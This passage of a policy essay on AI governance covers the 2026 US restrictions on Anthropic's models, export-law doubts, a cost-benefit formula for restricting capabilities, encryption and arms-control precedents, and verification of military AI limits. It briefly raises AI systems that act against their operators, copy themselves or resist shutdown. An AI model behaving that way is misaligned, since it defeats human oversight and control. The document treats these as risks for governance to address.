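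On 26 June, Lutnick let approved organisations and their foreign employees use Mythos 5 again. He withdrew the order on 30 June, and public access to Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic had promised to look for and report security risks and to work with the government on future releases. The department kept the right to reimpose the controls, according to Cyber Security News (2026).

The episode gave mixed evidence on whether an access ban can work. Anthropic withdrew a model from users worldwide almost immediately, which nobody could do with published weights. But it could not withdraw the model from foreigners alone, so the withdrawal went much further than the government's stated aim required.

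### Is using a model the same as receiving it?

Lawyers also doubted that the department had the power to issue the order. Under American export rules, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as an export to that person's home country. A Fable 5 customer receives answers but never sees the weights or the source code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls it "a considerable stretch" to treat this as a release of the technology.

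The government could reply that a customer can distil the model by collecting its answers. The Harvard essay responds by comparing this to ordinary software. Engineers can sometimes laboriously reconstruct something like a program's source code from the version a computer runs, yet the export rules do not treat giving that version to a foreigner in the United States as an export. By the same reasoning, access to a model should not count as a release of its weights just because a customer could distil it.

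Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) raises the objections that lawyers later made to the November rule on renting chips: the Bureau's past advice and a pending bill both suggested that the Bureau had no power over remote access. One of Anthropic's customers, a legal technology company with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June. Lutnick withdrew the order a week later, apparently before any court had ruled.

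Drafters can avoid this problem by writing the ban to cover offering a model as a service as well as distributing the model file. The AI Act does this by applying to systems that a company puts into service, whether or not customers receive a copy.

### When is a restriction worth its cost?

Anderljung and Hazell, who worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI, set out criteria for restricting an AI capability. They divide the response to misuse into three stages: limiting the capability, reducing the harm once someone misuses it, and punishing the person responsible or compensating victims afterwards. They generally prefer the later stages, because by then people know how the model was used. Before then, a developer often cannot tell whether a question about how to break into a network comes from a criminal or from the network's owner.

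In Anderljung and Hazell, in *Preventing Harms From AI Misuse*, the case for restricting a capability is strongest when some or all of these conditions hold:

- The harm from misuse is especially large.
- Measures at the later stages would not be enough by themselves.
- The restriction can target misuse without losing much legitimate use.

Their longer paper turns the trade-off into a formula. Suppose there are M misuses causing average harm h, and U legitimate uses with average value v. A restriction affects a share t of the misuses and a share f of the legitimate uses. In the cases it affects, it removes a share a of the harm and a share b of the value. They multiply two ratios:

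(M × h) / (U × v) × (t × a) / (f × b).

The first ratio compares the total harm with the total value, and the second measures how well the restriction targets misuse. Their product is the harm prevented divided by the value lost. If it is above 1, the restriction does more good than damage, leaving aside the cost of running it.

In an invented case, a model has 1,000 misuses and ten million legitimate uses, and the average misuse does 2,000 times as much harm as the average legitimate use does good. The first ratio, of total harm to total good, is 0.2. A filter that blocks 90 per cent of misuses and 2 per cent of legitimate uses has a targeting ratio of 45, so the result is 9, and the filter prevents nine times as much harm as the good it blocks. Deleting the model would block everything, so the targeting ratio would be 1 and the result 0.2. Deletion would therefore destroy five times as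 much value as the harm it prevented. If each misuse were ten times worse, the result for deletion would be 2, and even deletion would be justified.

The formula is less useful for rare catastrophes, because nobody knows how many attempts to expect and one success could outweigh everything else. It still shows why access restrictions suit general models better than possession bans do. Access restrictions preserve most of the value of lawful use, so they can be worthwhile at a much lower level of danger.

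Anderljung and Hazell apply their criteria to the drug-discovery model that Urbina's group altered to design poisons. They favour acting early because it is hard to defend every possible target against a new poison, and punishment comes after people have died. A company could host the model, block molecules above a set level of predicted toxicity, approve researchers who need to see the blocked molecules, and record who received what. They accept that some people would train their own version and think controls on making the chemicals would probably matter more.

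Fraud, one of their examples, is harder to filter because a deceptive email written for one victim may look much like a marketing email. A filter would either miss many frauds or block a lot of ordinary writing. They would still have the developer host the model, mainly to investigate users who repeatedly produced suspicious messages.

### The encryption precedent

During the 1990s, the United States had a supply ban on strong encryption software. Americans could write, own and use it freely, but they generally needed a licence to export it, because the government wanted to keep reading foreign communications. Companies could export weaker versions, typically with 40-bit keys. A 40-bit key has 2⁴⁰ possible values, or about 1.1 trillion, few enough for a determined person to try them all. In 1995 a French researcher, Damien Doligez, broke a message protected by the export version of the Netscape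 web browser this way in about eight days, using computers he had access to at work and at nearby institutions.

The controls failed to contain strong encryption. In 1991 an American programmer, Phil Zimmermann, wrote the encryption program PGP and gave it to friends, and copies soon reached other countries over the internet. Federal prosecutors investigated him for about three years, then dropped the case without charging him. The controls did not apply to printed books, so his supporters later published the program's source code on paper, shipped it to Europe and scanned it back into a computer. Foreign programmers also wrote their own encryption from published methods. By 1999 researchers at George Washington University had counted 805 encryption products made in 35 other countries. The government relaxed most of the controls in January 2000.

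The controls did delay the spread of strong encryption among ordinary users, who tended to keep whatever came with their browser. This mostly harmed people with nothing to hide from American intelligence, since spies and criminals had good reason to look for stronger encryption. The harm also outlasted the policy, as researchers found in 2015 that attackers could trick many websites into using the old export-grade encryption, which some software still supported.

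Publishing a model's weights resembles publishing PGP, because anyone can copy the file and nobody can take it back. The precedent applies much less to a hosted model. Encryption companies had to give customers the software, but Anthropic can sell the use of a model without giving anyone the weights. A competent programmer could also write an encryption program on an ordinary computer, while training a rival to the strongest models takes a large data centre. These differences make a ban easier to enforce, but only until somebody publishes an equally capable model.

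### Who keeps the capability?

An access ban leaves a dangerous capability with its developer and anyone the developer or the government approves. It therefore protects the lead of those who already have the capability, whereas a possession ban binds every party equally. Countries without a leading AI company could object to an access ban, as countries without a chemical industry objected to the export ban on war gases proposed in 1925.

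The June order shows how much discretion a government can gain. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* describes Lutnick's letter of 26 June as the start of a regime that gives Washington control over the release of the strongest models. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a short list of partners the same day, and Sobhan's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026) reports that the government had asked for this limit.

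Earlier in 2026, the Trump administration had put Anthropic on a national security blacklist after it refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. No public proof shows that this dispute influenced the order, but a government with such powers could use them to punish a company it disliked. Anthropic wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases, through a process set out in law with clear technical grounds. That would reduce the risk of abuse, though approved users would still have an ability that others lacked.

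An access ban is also vulnerable to theft, because the weights still exist. A possession ban that everyone obeyed would leave nothing to steal. An access ban also makes the weights more valuable, since fewer people can use the model legally. Fable 5 is available through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud services, so its weights are probably stored in many data centres. One successful theft could permanently end the ban's protection. The ban would therefore also have to require strong security, and it would still not stop the developer from misusing the model.

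### What defenders lose

Defenders need many of the same abilities as attackers. Anthropic understood that the reported technique was essentially asking Fable 5 to read some software and fix its flaws, which is routine work for security teams. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking for the June restrictions to be lifted. The sudden loss of the models also weakened American allies' cyber capabilities, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

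A developer can reduce this loss by approving defenders first. In April 2026, Anthropic released Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, through Project Glasswing. The programme had about 200 members by June, according to NDTV Profit's *What Makes Fable 5, Mythos 5 Prized Assets Of United States* (2026), and Anthropic said the model had uncovered thousands of software flaws. In September, OpenAI similarly limited Astra's most advanced cyber functions to selected users.

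Lists of approved users tend to favour large and well-known organisations. Much of the software that everyone relies on comes from volunteers or small companies, who may be slow to get approval or never hear of the programme. But when a large company finds and reports a flaw, everyone who installs the repair benefits. The arrangement therefore works best when approved users must report the flaws they find and people can fix them in time. It would help less in biology, because learning how to make a pathogen does not produce a vaccine.

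### How long would an access ban last?

A ban on providing access to one company's model loses most of its value when another developer publishes an equally capable model. Open-weight models recently trailed closed ones by about four to seven months in hacking ability, so a ban that left other developers free to publish might stop being effective within a year.

Suppose 95 per cent of the people whom the filter blocks from misusing the model turn to a published one, while legitimate users put up with the refusals. The filter then prevents only a twentieth as much harm for the same lost value, so the result of the earlier formula falls from 9 to 0.45, and the developer would do better to remove the filter. If legitimate users switched just as readily, the result would stay at 9, but the filter would prevent little harm and sacrifice little value.

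A few months can still be valuable in cybersecurity if defenders use the model first and fix the vulnerabilities it finds. This is the best argument for restricted releases such as Mythos Preview. It holds even if the capability doesn't stay secret, but only if people install the fixes, which hospitals and small businesses often do slowly.

A longer ban would have to bind every developer able to build an equally capable model, including those in China, before any of them published one. It would require less than a possession ban, because companies could keep their models and continue selling access to most of their capabilities. Governments would still need to agree on which capabilities to restrict and who could have them.

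## Does AI governance fall back on bans on use?

Once anyone can download a model with a dangerous capability, restricting access to other models achieves little, and inspectors cannot find every copy. Governments can still prohibit harmful uses and prepare for the ones they fail to prevent. The delegates who negotiated the 1925 Geneva Protocol likewise settled for banning the use of poison gas. Several writers on AI make arguments that support this approach, although they expect preparation to help more than law.

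### The argument from spread

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), policy researcher and former OpenAI board member Helen Toner distinguishes policies aimed at the most advanced models from policies aimed at a fixed level of ability. Governments can track the most advanced models by watching the largest computing clusters. But a terrorist needs only a model good enough to, say, help a novice attack a power grid. The first model to reach that level may be extremely expensive, but the cost of matching it then falls quickly.

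She compares this to a world in which a nuclear bomb needs less uranium every year. Inspectors would start by watching enrichment plants, but eventually they would have to watch anyone with enough land, because soil naturally contains traces of uranium. The rules would become more invasive while catching fewer people. Estimates of how fast an AI capability becomes cheap to reproduce vary widely, but most support her general point.

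Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that AI lacks the physical bottleneck that made nuclear weapons controls enforceable. Bombs depend on enriched uranium, and controlling them took decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation. They think a government determined to stop AI from spreading would have to restrict open-weight models, then license hosted ones, and might end up restricting where researchers can work. They ask supporters of such controls to say where they would stop.

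The claim that AI governance falls back on bans on use is overstated for models that nobody has built yet, since training the largest ones takes many chips, which are scarce and countable. The claim is probably right for capabilities a year or two behind the best models. The MIRI draft treaty, which would restrict research as well as chips, is a good example of the escalation that people who make this claim fear.

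Kapoor and Narayanan call an intervention "extraordinary" to the extent that it restricts people before harm occurs, burdens people who are not responsible for the harm, and bypasses normal lawmaking. A criminal law against attacking a hospital's computers with AI does none of these. A possession ban does the first two even if a parliament passes it in the usual way. The American order that cut off Fable 5 in June 2026 arguably did all three.

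They also describe a case in which lawmakers narrowed a proposed ban. In 1995, after the Oklahoma City bombing, Senator Dianne Feinstein introduced a bill whose first draft would have made it a crime to distribute bomb-making instructions on the internet. The version Congress eventually passed covered only people who knowingly helped someone commit a crime.

Neither essay recommends relying on use bans. Toner supports short delays in releasing dangerous capabilities and thinks chip export controls could limit who trains the most advanced models. But if a government gives up on controlling who holds a capability, its main remaining legal tool is a rule on how people use it.

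### Who would obey a ban on use?

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that states must keep dangerous AI away from terrorists and other rogue actors. Toner summarises their plan as tracking advanced chips, guarding the weights of dangerous models and building in safeguards against misuse. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think rival governments could cooperate on this, much as the United States and the Soviet Union both tried to limit the spread of nuclear weapons.

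One of their arguments is that some attacks are much easier to carry out than to defend against. A new pathogen could spread around the world before anyone had a vaccine, and the operators of power grids and water systems are slow to update old equipment. If this argument is right, preventing one attack could justify years of burdensome restrictions.

A use ban works by deterrence. Suppose somebody would gain G from a forbidden act, has a chance p of being caught, and would then lose F. The ban deters them if

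p × F > G.

Raising the penalty for an attack does little to deter a terrorist who expects to die in it, whereas most companies and governments have a great deal to lose. Many countries also already criminalize making a pathogen as a weapon and breaking into a computer, whether or not AI helped. A new law against using AI for either would mostly add another charge. For private criminals, falling back on use bans therefore means relying on existing laws.

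Many countries punish preparing for a harmful act as well as committing it, so the objection that bans on use let the police act only after the harm is too strong. In Britain, for example, section 5 of the Terrorism Act 2006 makes it a crime to prepare a terrorist act, so the police can arrest somebody who has only made plans. They still have to learn of the plans. The developer of a hosted model may notice suspicious requests and report them, but nobody monitors a downloaded model running on a private computer.

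This weakness is more serious in treaties that ban use, because the first violation may be the attack itself. Other states can punish the violator and perhaps discourage the next one, but that helps much less if the first attack starts a pandemic.

A use ban does almost nothing to stop an AI system that acts against the wishes of the people running it. The system has not promised to obey the ban, and a court cannot fine or imprison it. A law could punish its operators for carelessness, but a rule meant to prevent the problem would have to apply earlier, when developers train the system or give it access to other computers. Toner says her argument does not cover this danger. She writes that people have long experience with new tools in the wrong hands but none with machines more capable than themselves.

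### What Trump and Xi agreed

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The next day the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told CNBC that they had agreed that humans should be involved in military uses of AI (*Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, The Straits Times).

Bessent first said that, under the agreement, humans should be involved in "any military decisions", and then that no "major military operation" should start without a human. An army that let a drone choose and destroy a single truck would violate the first version but probably not the second.

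The Chinese account is vaguer. According to *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), from the state news agency Xinhua, Xi said that the two countries should guard against the safety risks of AI and keep it under human control. The report does not mention military decisions. Neither account refers to a written text, and Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how the agreement would work.

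The United States and China may still work out the details of their understanding. In September they agreed to hold talks, which the White House called a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and expected to begin by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). For now, the understanding is a statement of intent that only one side has described in public. Even if they put it in writing, both countries could still build any military AI they liked.

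### The talks on autonomous weapons

Governments have spent more than a decade discussing autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons with excessive or indiscriminate effects. *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (News, 2026) explains that an autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets by itself once a person has activated it, and that person may not know what it will hit or when. A remotely piloted drone is not autonomous in this sense if its operator chooses what to attack and when, and some autonomous weapons do not use AI at all.

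A group of government experts worked on the subject for three years. According to a United Nations transcript, its chair told a meeting that the group had adopted its report by consensus on 4 September 2026. The experts had agreed on elements of possible rules but not on whether the rules should be binding.

The treaty's review conference in Geneva could not settle that either. It ended early on 21 November with a two-year mandate for the experts to develop an instrument and recommend its legal form. Around 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel were opposed, according to Reuters' *Nations agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*. Decisions require consensus among the treaty's 128 parties, so a single country can block them. Russia's objections to the rules of procedure forced some formal meetings to be cancelled.

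*UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (News, 2026) reports that the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the outcome a "significant achievement" and said a binding treaty was still possible. The UN secretary-general had wanted a binding treaty by the end of 2026. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity, noting that 163 states had supported negotiations in a UN committee in October.

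The Red Cross wants more than a ban on use. It would prohibit autonomous weapons that behave unpredictably or directly target people, and restrict how states develop and use the rest. The convention's 1995 protocol on blinding lasers offers a possible compromise. It prohibits using such lasers or transferring them to anyone, but not developing or keeping them. A similar protocol for autonomous weapons would not require states to search for hidden software, and it might also limit sales to armed groups.

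Some observers would prefer negotiations outside the convention, where no country has a veto. Governments negotiated the 1997 landmine ban this way, and it covers stockpiles as well as use. But the United States, Russia and China never joined, and in 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states, all of which border Russia, announced they were leaving. A treaty on autonomous weapons could also lose members if the main military powers stayed out.

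### Red lines

The French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society launched the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, a campaign for wider limits, at the UN in September 2025. The call asks governments to agree by the end of 2026 on things that AI must never do, with strong means of enforcement. More than 300 prominent people have signed it, including Ahmet Üzümcü, a former head of the OPCW, and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist.

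The campaign distinguishes limits on how people may use AI from limits on how AI systems may behave, meaning what the systems can do. It gives examples of both without endorsing particular limits. Many of its examples of limits on behaviour would in practice restrict release or development.

| Campaign's example | Its category | What it would prohibit | Kind of ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI making nuclear launch decisions | Use | Delegating the decision | Use |
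| Weapons that kill without meaningful human control | Use | Deploying and using them | Use |
| AI agents able to disrupt critical infrastructure | Behaviour | Releasing them without controls | Access |
| AI that helps people make weapons of mass destruction | Behaviour | Deploying it | Mostly access |
| AI that can copy or greatly improve itself without permission | Behaviour | Developing and deploying it | Development |
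| AI that people cannot shut down after losing control | Behaviour | Developing it | Development |

The limits on behaviour deal better with terrorists and uncontrolled systems, because they apply before anyone causes harm. They also bring back the problem of definition. To enforce the limit on cyberattacks, for instance, somebody would have to decide whether a model finds and exploits flaws faster than defenders can repair them, which depends on the defenders as much as on the model.

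The campaign suggests an international body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. Its inspectors would have to test models, but tests cannot show that a model lacks an ability. They could more easily check whether a developer had carried out agreed tests and installed agreed safeguards.

The deadline was ambitious, because even the campaign's suggested timetable ends with either a UN resolution inviting negotiations or a statement by willing governments launching them, and a binding treaty would take longer. The Shenzhen understanding and the Geneva mandate both concern military AI, and neither includes the enforcement that the campaign asked for.

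### Would anyone notice a violation?

Megan Lamberth and Paul Scharre explain in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (2023) why limits on military AI are difficult to verify. A weapon is autonomous because of its software, which outsiders cannot see. A drone that needs a person's permission to fire may look identical to one that does not. Inspectors who read the code might learn how to defeat the weapon, so its owner has reason to keep them out. The owner could also install different software after the inspection.

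Lamberth and Scharre therefore consider limits on things that outsiders can observe, such as a weapon's physical features or behaviour, as well as intrusive inspections and controls on chips. Behaviour is the most relevant of these to a use ban. If a drone finds and attacks a new target after an enemy jams its radio link, no person can have approved that target. But the drone's owner could claim that the operator chose the target before losing contact, and an observer on the ground might be unable to disprove this. A News notes that public information often does not show how far people were involved in a particular attack.

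Violations of a ban on use are easier to detect for chemical weapons than for AI targeting. Sarin leaves traces that a laboratory can identify, so investigators can establish that somebody broke the ban even if they cannot immediately say who. They cannot tell from a bomb crater whether a person or a program picked the target.

### The case of nuclear command

In November 2024 Xi Jinping and Joe Biden, then the US president, affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The red lines campaign cites this as proof that rival powers can agree on limits to AI. The commitment is also a good test of whether a ban on use is easier to verify than a ban on possession.

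A ban on possessing AI that could be used to decide on nuclear war would be close to meaningless, because any strong language model can classify a summary of radar data as showing an attack or not. States would have to ban general models altogether or define a special ability to manage nuclear war, which no test could measure safely.

A ban on use is much easier to state than a ban on development or possession. Between a warning and a launch, sensors detect something, analysts interpret it, advisers recommend a response, a leader decides, and crews carry out the order. The ban applies to the leader's decision, so AI may still help with the analysis, and a country can keep every model it owns.

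Verification is no easier, though. A satellite can photograph a missile silo but cannot show who or what has the authority to launch. No nuclear power is likely to let foreign inspectors examine its command system, since what they learned would help an enemy disable it. Even if one did, its engineers could change the software soon after the inspection. There might be no clear evidence of a violation until a launch, and perhaps not even then, because observers could not tell from the missile whether a person or a program had launched it.

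The Soviet Union's Perimeter system, built during the 1980s, gives some reason for concern about secrecy. It could pass on an order to launch if a nuclear attack had killed the leadership. By most accounts, its designers considered making it fully automatic but kept a small crew in a bunker to take the final step. The Western public learned of Perimeter only in the early 1990s.

A country could also obey the ban without gaining much safety. Suppose its warning system produces n false alarms a year that look serious enough to justify a launch, and the person in charge recognises a share c of them as false. The expected number of mistaken launches is

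n × (1 − c).

The person helps only if c is high, which depends on having time and independent information. In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported five American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged the report false, partly because a real attack would have involved many more missiles and ground radar had detected nothing. If he had seen only a computer's confident summary, he might have had no reason to doubt it. A treaty could require a second source of information and a minimum review time, but compliance with those requirements would be as hard to inspect as the decision itself.

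The ban may still hold, because leaders have little to gain by breaking it. Few would want a program to start a nuclear war on their behalf. The main exception is a government that fears losing its leadership in a surprise attack, which was the fear behind Perimeter.

Drones are harder to restrict because an army whose radio links keep failing has a strong incentive to let its drones choose targets, and its enemy probably has the same incentive. Bans on use avoid the worst problems of defining and destroying what is banned, and they let people keep useful models. But they are easier to verify only when the forbidden use leaves clear evidence, and when it leaves none, they depend on states wanting to comply.

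### Preparing for the capability to spread

If some people will obtain a dangerous capability and ignore the law, societies can try to make their attacks less harmful. Toner calls the time available for this an "adaptation buffer". It begins when experts can clearly foresee what a coming model will be able to do, and ends when the capability is widely available. If the forecast comes w months before the first model with the capability, and others take another s months to catch up, defenders have

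w + s months.

Open-weight models have recently lagged four to seven months behind the leading models in hacking ability, so six months' warning would give defenders 10 to 13 months to prepare. Toner would extend that time by improving forecasts and delaying the release of the most dangerous abilities.

She suggests using the time to help the operators of power grids and other essential services improve their security, to build better defensive software, and to plan for recovery after large attacks. For biology, she lists wider screening of DNA orders, stockpiles of protective equipment, earlier detection of outbreaks, and drugs that work against many viruses. She offers these as illustrations and stresses that she is not an expert in either field.

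Kapoor and Narayanan find the history of computer security encouraging. Programmers have long had tools called fuzzers that feed a program huge numbers of unusual inputs until something goes wrong. Fuzzers find flaws on a scale no person could match, and anyone can download them. Defenders adopted them widely, helped by fuller access to their own software than attackers had. The transition to an internet full of automated attacks was still painful, and for a while teenagers could bring down major shopping sites.

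The comparison is only partly reassuring. A fuzzer usually finds a crash, and an expert must then work out whether an attacker could exploit it. Astra can do much of that work, so it could remove a step that used to limit unskilled attackers. Large software companies may keep up by using such models first. But schools, hospitals and small government agencies often lack the staff to install security fixes promptly, and Kapoor and Narayanan accept that these institutions are at real risk.

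Biological defences take longer. In the COVID-19 pandemic, regulators first authorised a thoroughly tested vaccine about eleven months after scientists had published the virus's genome, which was exceptionally fast. Manufacturing enough doses for the world took much longer. DNA screening policy has been slower still, even though screening is widely supported. The new American rules will take full effect about 25 years after scientists synthesised poliovirus. At that pace, a country will not do much with a buffer of 13 months unless it starts well before the forecast.

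Kapoor and Narayanan blame this slowness on how policy gets made. Building resilience takes legislation, money and cooperation among many agencies, any of which can hold it up. A president can restrict an AI company with a single order, which is also satisfying because the company bears the burden. Their own proposal has a related weakness. They count it as an advantage that AI companies do not pay for resilience, but at present the bill often falls to a hospital or town council with little money to spare.

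A better argument for building defenses is that controls on spread can fail all at once. If one discovery made dangerous models cheap to train, a country that had relied only on restricting them would have no other protection. Better vaccines and repaired software would still work, and they would also help against natural outbreaks and attackers who do not use AI.

Toner acknowledges that resilience could fail. Someone might find a technique that suddenly makes published models much better at hacking, which would leave no buffer. Several dangerous capabilities might also arrive within a few years, along with economic and political upheaval, and she is pessimistic about how society would cope with that. Defenders would then need more time than forecasts and a lag of a few months could provide, and only slower development or tighter control over the models would give them that time.
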